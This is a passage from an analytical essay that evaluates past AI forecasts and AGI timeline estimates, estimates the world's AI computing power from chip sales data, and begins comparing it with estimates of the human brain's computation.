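Predictions that attract attention, by contrast, have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them, five of which had come due by early September. Only one came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too early. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025,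 and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. People remember bold predictions, so the sample leans towards early dates. Grading predictions only as right or wrong also treats one that comes true six months late the same as one that is decades out, although the first could still have been useful to a planner.

### Test scores and loosely defined events

Forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly young AI professionals, who made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year beforehand. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were 7 points too high on a programming test, 13 too low on a test of computer use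 and 20 too low on a cybersecurity test. Their worst miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

Some of this accuracy was probably luck, since forecasters who had seen much the same evidence made different predictions. The survey's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by December 2025, while Todd, writing later, expected only 32% by December 2026.

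Even real skill at predicting next year's AI test scores would not settle the date of advanced AI, because people can agree on those scores and still disagree by decades about what they mean for the rest of the economy. Half of the 421 respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that this half predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this to happen later.

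Tests also become less informative as AI improves. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within two months METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's test contains few tasks that long, so the 95% range for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's forecast for December might already have come true in March, but the test was too imprecise to show whether it had.

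Clear definitions help a forecaster less when the event is far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The question was fairly clear, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that median, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

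Forecasts of "AGI" also lack a definition. The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count. Benaich could check the report's ten predictions for the previous year against their conditions, and he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee doubts that anyone will be able to mark the AGI prediction.

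Specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how quickly that success fades as questions become less ordinary. The arrival of advanced AI has no precedent from which to estimate how often forecasts of it come true, so good scores on election questions are little evidence that these systems can predict when it will happen.

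### Hotz's own forecasts

When Yudkowsky asked Hotz how he knew that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, Hotz granted that prediction is hard. But he said that in 2015 he had forecast that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. He knew the subject from his work at comma.ai.

Taken literally, the forecast was already wrong when he cited it, because Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026) that the company now gives more than half a million rides a week. If Hotz meant a car that can drive itself anywhere, he was right. Waymo operates only in certain cities, and in November it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after several of its cars entered a construction closure and California barred its fleet from freeways.

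Hotz was therefore wrong about whether the machines would exist but roughly right about how far they would spread. Forecasts of advanced AI can fail in the same way. Someone worried about a laboratory losing control of an AI system needs to know when the first such system will exist, while a minister planning for unemployment needs to know when millions of copies will be at work.

Hotz's ten-year forecast runs until August 2033. AI has solved mathematical problems that defeated the best mathematicians, but no system is yet far beyond the best people across most intellectual work, so the forecast still stands. Nobody can confirm it for almost seven years, though a single new system could refute it sooner. Hotz stated it in two ways, that there would be no superintelligence and that none would have the power to kill humanity. If a superintelligence without that power appears in 2031, only the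 first version will have failed. Because Hotz gave no probability, even if he turns out to be right, it will be unclear whether he judged the odds well or was lucky.

### How the main estimates have moved

Surveys of AI researchers have the longest record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a 2016 survey, whose combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, with a 2019 survey that gave 2060. Although the overall date changed little, researchers who took part in both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076. A 2022 survey again gave 2060, but a 2023 survey gave 2047.

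The wording of a question can affect the forecast more than developments in AI do. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post them, have moved further than the surveys. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and 5 years away more recently, though these figures are only a rough guide. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus question. Its definition of AGI requires some skill with robots, which may come late, but not the ability to carry out long projects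 or produce new scientific ideas, so a machine could qualify and still be unable to do most office jobs. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition in 2022, their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, the panel that Todd joined. In spring 2026, it asked experts when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee says the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

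Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect advanced AI much sooner, and they have revised their dates in both directions. When they published the scenario *AI 2027*, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. That December, the same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group now forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By August his median was November 2027, two years earlier than at the start of the year.

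The ranges for August come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Even chance by | 10% and 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2058 | |
| 2019 | AI researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 | |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2027 (10% only) |
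| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2037 (10% only) |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |

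One of the group's methods is simple enough to do by hand. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed in August 2026, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive when they reached 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival in May 2028.

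People disagree even about how much AI speeds up programmers today. A METR study found that they work at between 1.04 and 1.2 times normal speed, though METR thought its figures were too low. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 times on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting speed-up of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. Better measurements of today's speed-up could narrow that range.

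### The revision of November 2026

The group revised its forecast again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

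Their main reason was METR's report on how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Its central estimate was 1.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

The number behind the changed forecast is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's 95% range as 1.5 to 2.8, and says that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is 1.1, very little has changed.

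In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured only how quickly AI is taking over AI research. An AI that excels at this may still need data from medicine, law or manufacturing to match the best experts in those fields, and collecting the data could take years. People who expect advanced AI to arrive late usually think that matching experts outside AI research will be the slow step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli's objection weakens the forecast for AI that outperforms experts at everything, but has little effect on the forecast for AI that can do AI research.

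In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target shows where OpenAI will put its money and staff, but a company may set a date to motivate employees or attract investors. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the target and will decide for itself what counts as success.

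The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments impose a pause in 2027 and no such AI appears, that won't make the forecast wrong. This is the useful kind of forecast for anyone who wants to choose the date, because it estimates what would happen without a delay.

### What errors of this size do to a plan

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%. This disagreement hardly matters to someone dividing a budget. In the earlier example of a budget split between early, middle and late dates, suppose "early" means 2027 and the two estimates are 45% and 60%. A planner who uses the wrong one loses the equivalent of about 4% of the budget. But a planner who uses 10% when the right figure is 60% loses the equivalent of nearly half the budget.

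Differences between whole groups of forecasters therefore matter much more to a planner than differences between neighbouring forecasts. LEAP's experts and *AI 2027* put roughly comparable events decades apart, and a good record of forecasting test scores cannot show which is right. A planner can only give some weight to both. Mowshowitz reaches a similar rule, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

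A change in the forecast does more harm to a single project than to a budget. In less than eight months, Kokotajlo's median moved by two years, longer than many safety projects last. A researcher who began a two-year project in January because there seemed to be plenty of time could have had good reason to regret it by August. Revisions like this are a reason to prefer work that produces useful results before it is finished.

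Past errors don't justify moving every date earlier, because forecasts have been wrong, and have been revised, in both directions. Recent forecasts of AI abilities have mostly been too slow, but the famous predictions were too early. The researchers who answered twice moved their date 14 years later, and the *AI 2027* group moved its date later before moving it earlier. Forecasters can't tell which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would already have made it.

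The forecasts agree much more about the early end of the range of dates than about the late end. In August the three members of the *AI 2027* group were within five months of each other on when the chance of an Automated Coder would reach 10%. They were more than two years apart on when it would reach 50%, and 40 years apart on 90%. They share a model and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be. But the researchers surveyed in 2023, who on average expected a much later date, also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2027.

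Yudkowsky is therefore right that nobody can name the year advanced AI will arrive, and the forecasting record gives little support to anyone who claims to know it to within five years. But a 10% chance within a few years is enough to justify preparations that take that long. Hotz needed to be confident that nothing would happen before 2033, which is harder to establish. Forecasters who failed to foresee FrontierMath scores sixteen months ahead cannot give him that confidence, so it would have to come from his count of the world's computing power.

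## How much computing power the world's machines have

Hotz gave no source for the 2 zettaFLOPS he credited to the world's machines in 2023. Earlier researchers had published totals that differed by factors of hundreds. Chip makers' accounts have since made a much better count possible, at least for AI chips.

### Early totals

In a well-known early count, published in *Science* in 2011, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but if the two are treated as equal, about 6,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match all the general-purpose computers of 2007 combined.

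In 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik put the world's total far higher, at 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, then estimated 0.2 to 1.5 zettaFLOPS for 2015. It rejected Naik's range because the hardware would have cost too much. A good gaming card in 2015 cost about ten cents per gigaFLOPS (a billion operations a second), so 1,000 zettaFLOPS would have cost about $100 trillion, more than the world produced that year. Extending Hilbert and López's figure at 58% growth a year gives about 0.25 zettaFLOPS for 2015, near the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

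AI Impacts now warns that its page is out of date. In 2015, nearly all computing power was in PCs, phones, consoles and ordinary servers. Since then, Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue has risen from $15 billion to $115 billion in two years, and a count that starts from household devices would miss most of the growth.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

No company publishes a full list of the AI chips it has sold. Epoch AI works the numbers out from what companies tell their investors. Its method for Nvidia, the largest seller, can be followed with the figures for the twelve months from February 2023:

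1. Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from "compute", which means chips and servers but not networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this was hardware and the rest software and cloud services, which leaves about $37.7 billion.
2. Nvidia does not regularly break its sales down by chip, but its executives comment on them. Epoch AI uses those comments to put the H100's share at about 80%, or $30.2 billion.
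3. Press and analyst reports suggest that an H100 cost between $27,000 and $35,000 in 2023. Dividing by the middle of that range, about $30,700, gives 980,000 chips.
4. Each chip then counts according to its peak number of 8-bit operations per second, relative to the H100's.

Epoch AI's detailed model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 1.05 million H100s for the same twelve months.

The last step makes a large difference, because chips differ so much. These figures come from Epoch AI's sales data:

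| Chip | Maker | H100-equivalents per chip | Rated power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 1,270 watts |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 | 700 |
| H20 (made for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 2,670 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 1,130 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 410 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 570 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 740 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 1,130 |

On some older chips, such as the A100, the 8-bit operations use whole numbers, so strictly speaking they are not floating-point operations, though they do similar work when a model runs.

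Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the model's net undercount was a little under a million H100-equivalents, which is small compared with a world total that was then approaching or had passed 15 million.

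The other makers' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own TPU chips and buys them through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts, then estimates the price of a chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the parts. For AMD, it can use revenue, as it does for Nvidia. For Huawei, it has to combine outside analysts' estimates, and it asks readers not to take the error ranges too literally.

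Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon. The company has disclosed some sales of its Trainium2 chip, and its large data centres indicate a minimum number of chips, but the central estimates rest on indirect evidence. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Its range for H100 sales in the third quarter of 2024 is narrower, at 676,000 to 930,000, while its range for Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter is 216,000 to 535,000.

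Some of these errors cancel out when the estimates for all the makers are added together, but not those that affect many chips at once, such as overestimating what large buyers pay.

### From chips to zettaFLOPS

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published that figure on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later estimated that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in operation on 31 March.

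An H100's peak speed is 0.99 petaFLOPS in a 16-bit format and 1.98 petaFLOPS in an 8-bit one. The total for March was therefore:

- 20.2 million × 0.99 petaFLOPS, or about 20 zettaFLOPS, at 16-bit precision;
- 20.2 million × 1.98 petaFLOPS, or about 40 zettaFLOPS, at 8-bit precision.

The 16-bit figure assumes that other chips also run at half their 8-bit speed, as most do.

If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate for the year to mid-2026, it grew by a factor of 1.61 between the end of March and 30 September 2026, reaching roughly 33 million H100-equivalents. The estimate stops at 30 September because that was the end of the last full calendar quarter before Epoch AI last updated its sales database, on 24 November.

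The best single estimate of the world's AI computing power is therefore **about 33 zettaFLOPS at 16-bit precision at the end of September 2026**, or about 65 at 8-bit precision. Hotz's estimate for the brain is in 16-bit operations, so it should be compared with the 16-bit figure. Because sales and the last six months' growth are uncertain, the true 16-bit figure could reasonably be from 25 to 45 zettaFLOPS.

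Google's chip supply offers a rough check on this estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. If the world total rose from 20.2 to 32.6 million, it grew by about 6 million a quarter, and Google's chips made up about a third of that growth. That share is high, since Nvidia had supplied over 60% of all AI computing power by January and Amazon also makes a good deal, but it is believable just after Google's supply doubled. If Google's share was smaller, the world total is higher than 33 million.

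*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites together have about 12 million H100-equivalents and account for about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of 44 million for July, but the true total must have been lower, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction and only working chips count as deployed.

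### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips from the main makers. It leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards and its chips for self-driving cars, as well as phones, PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers. Its figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for most of Google's chips and 2024 for the others.

Nobody keeps a comparable record of everything else, but round numbers are enough to see whether it matters. The number of devices and the average speeds in this table are assumptions, and any row could be wrong by a factor of two or three:

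| Machines | Number in use | Average 16-bit speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 1 teraFLOPS | 5 zettaFLOPS |
| PCs without a gaming card | 1.2 billion | 2 | 2.4 |
| PCs with a gaming card | 200 million | 20 | 4 |
| Game consoles | 150 million | 15 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary servers | 100 million | 5 | 0.5 |

These come to about 14 zettaFLOPS. AI chips from smaller makers might add one or two more, since Epoch AI believes the makers it follows account for the large majority. Chips sold before 2022 add very little, because few were sold and they were slow. Including everything left out would raise the total from 33 to nearly 50 zettaFLOPS, less than one doubling.

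The 8-bit total is less certain. Recent phones have special circuits for AI, and their makers advertise tens of trillions of 8-bit operations a second. A billion phones at 30 trillion operations a second each would add 30 zettaFLOPS to the 65 zettaFLOPS in AI chips.

But most of this power is of little use for advanced AI. A phone running at full speed would soon overheat or drain its battery. It also has too little memory for a leading model, and home internet connections are far too slow for a million phones to work together on one model. It therefore makes sense to leave consumer devices out when estimating what AI companies can do. They do belong in the total when comparing all machines with all humans, as Hotz does. On these assumptions, consumer devices alone probably exceeded his figure of 2 zettaFLOPS when he wrote.

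### Delivered, running and busy

After delivery, a chip may wait months for a building, a power supply or a cooling system. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready to install, so they exceed the capacity in operation. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a three-month delay means that 27% more chips have been delivered than are running. If 33 million H100-equivalents were running in September, customers might have received about 42 million.

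The sales figures also include chips that have since been scrapped, but sales are growing so quickly that this hardly matters. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023. If all of those chips had been scrapped, the present total would be only 5% lower.

Running chips are not always busy, and even busy ones seldom reach their rated speed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, its H100s ran at 38% to 43% of their peak speed, even though Meta had every reason to use them efficiently. At 40%, the world's chips, rated at 33 zettaFLOPS in total, would do about 13 zettaFLOPS of useful arithmetic. Chips that sit idle at night or while waiting for a user to reply would lower the average further.

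Much of this capacity is also outside the companies that build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them:

| Company | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
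| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, at most about two fifths of the world's total at the time. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller AI developers and the ordinary business of companies like Google and Meta. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its share for research and training, and the other half to run its products for about a billion people.

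These differences matter when estimating what a single developer could do. At the end of 2025, the best-supplied company had about 1.7 zettaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, split between many projects and buildings. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. That one site would then have more than half the computing power that Hotz estimated for all the world's machines three years earlier.

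### How fast the total is growing

In the last quarter of 2022, AI chip makers sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents. In the same quarter of 2023 they sold about 534,000, nearly six times as many, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth has since slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months.

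That is the growth of new capacity. Total capacity grew faster for a while, because there was so little of it when the buying rush of 2023 began. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 640,000 H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to the end of June 2023, six weeks before Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky. The figure for September 2026 is about fifty times that. The earlier sum leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so the true increase is somewhat smaller. But even a thirtyfold rise would be nearly five doublings in a little over three years, while Hotz's four-year doubling time would give less than one.

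At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips less than a year old make up 60% of the total computing power, and those less than two years old make up 84%. Gaps in the sales data for earlier years therefore have little effect on the total.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are too weak to rule out chance. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

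### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For each operation per second listed on its specification sheet, the average chip became nearly 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

When a chip runs a language model, its speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. An H100 can do nearly 600 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but a weight stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that served one user would therefore leave its arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time.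 AI companies get round this by serving hundreds of users together, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them.

This works less well with agents. A model stores its intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. An agent that has read a large body of code and tried several repairs may have built up hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chip must read much of that cache for each new token, and it can't share the work between users because every user's cache is different. A large cache also takes up memory that could hold another user's session.

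Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long sessions like these now dominate traffic on commercial AI systems. Their chip test uses sessions of up to a million tokens, in which the model can take more than 95% of its input from its cache. Because very little of the input at each step is new, the chip does relatively little arithmetic but must fetch a great deal of stored data.

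Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip and have to be spread over several. Those chips must exchange results to produce each token, so a slow link delays them all. H100s usually came in servers of eight. Nvidia now sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks that join 72 of them with fast links, so a large model and its users' caches can be spread over many more chips without long waits.

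Counting in H100-equivalents misses these improvements. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and Epoch AI counts the two as equal. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, counts as only 15% of an H100, although it can fetch data from memory slightly faster than the H100. A Chinese company with a million H20s would therefore count as having 150,000 H100s, though for running agents it might have the equivalent of considerably more.

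Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, is an attempt to fix this by adding memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of operations per second. The recent jump also reverses an older pattern, reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, in which arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed only every 4.1. Over ten years, that would make arithmetic 20 times faster and memory only about five times faster, so chips spent more and more of their time waiting for data.

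Hotz's comparison is in FLOP/s, so 2.6-fold is the right growth rate for it. The other rate, a doubling in under six months, is a better guide to how many AI workers companies can employ at once. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

### Electricity and other limits

In January 2026, AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. This figure seems to cover only the chips, since 15 million H100s at 700 watts each would use 10.5 gigawatts. Data centres also need power for cooling and other equipment, and Epoch AI finds that they typically draw about twice the rated power of their AI chips. The data centres therefore probably needed around 20 gigawatts.

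OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its own power capacity over several years. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing power gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025, a fall of about a quarter each year. At 1.1 kilowatts each, the world's 33 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 would need about 36 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also puts the power use of the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

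If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the electricity needed per unit keeps falling by a quarter a year, power use will nearly double each year and pass 120 gigawatts by September 2028. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts on average and has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. At that share, American AI data centres would need almost a fifth as much electricity in September 2028 as the whole country uses now. Utilities have seldom had to add supply nearly that fast, so a shortage of electricity could well slow growth in computing power before the end of the decade, unless new chips save more power than recent ones have.

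In 2025, chip makers had enough processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a single unit. Both depend on specialised factories that take years to build, which is the kind of physical limit Hotz had in mind. Even so, output has grown far faster than he assumed.

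Money may run short first. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, but spending can't triple every year for long unless revenue does too.

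Even if chip output stopped growing, the world's total AI computing power would keep rising for some time. Makers now add about 7 million H100-equivalents a quarter. At that fixed rate, the total would rise from 33 million in September 2026 to 61 million a year later and 89 million the year after. If the total instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 82 million and then 206 million. At the fixed rate, the next doubling would take about fourteen months instead of nine, and the one after that would take more than two years.

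## How much computation a human brain performs

Hotz credited every person with 20 petaFLOPS, but the figure is much older than his blog post. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made it well known in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Seven years earlier he had already published it in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), a column for *Library Journal*. His sum runs as follows:

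1. A brain has about 100 billion neurons.
2. Each neuron has about 1,000 connections, so there are about 100 trillion connections in all.
3. Each connection makes about 200 calculations a second, so the brain makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

If one calculation is one FLOP, that comes to 20 petaFLOPS. Hotz multiplied the same numbers, taking 200 times a second as a neuron's maximum firing rate.

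### What the sum counts

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike runs along a fibre called the axon, which branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The receiving neuron collects these signals, mostly on branches called dendrites, and fires its own spike when their combined effect is strong enough.

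None of these steps is a floating-point operation. A neuron does not store numbers as digits or multiply them, so nobody can look up a brain's speed as they can a chip's. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations per second a computer would need to run a program that does what the brain does. The estimate depends on the program and on how closely the program has to imitate the brain.

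The simplest program gives each synapse a weight, a number that represents its strength. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's running total. The amount of computation this takes depends on the number of synapses and how often spikes reach them.

Kurzweil's first two factors are still reasonable. Neuroscientists usually estimate that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and 100 trillion synapses is at the low end of the usual range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. But 200 a second is close to a peak firing rate, and the average is far lower. The most thorough study of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which Open Philanthropy published. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for it. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020),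 he puts the average at 0.1 to 1 spike a second. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's estimate would fall by a factor of 200, to 10¹⁴.

Different errors can produce similar totals, so two estimates that agree on the total may disagree on every factor behind it. *Brain limits*, a page on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, assumes ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil but only about ten spikes a second, and reaches 10¹⁶.

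The 200 makes more sense as the number of times a second that a program updates each connection. Ordinary artificial neural networks do the arithmetic for every connection at every step, even when the signal is zero, though a better program could skip the silent connections. At 200 steps a second, there is one step every five milliseconds, which is a reasonable interval. Each update takes two operations, so the total on this interpretation is 40 petaFLOPS.

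In his 2005 book, Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to do what every region of the brain does, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). His 2024 book lowers this to 10¹⁴, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book. His original calculation also gives 10¹⁴ at one spike a second.

### Modelling the neurons

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. A builder could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

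He used four methods and gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the signals that cells send each other. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes those signals, so a program can leave out everything else. The formula is

total FLOP/s = neuron signalling + learning + other kinds of signalling.

For neuron signalling, Carlsmith multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough to add a weight to a total, and the rest covers complications, such as a spike's effect building up and fading over time.

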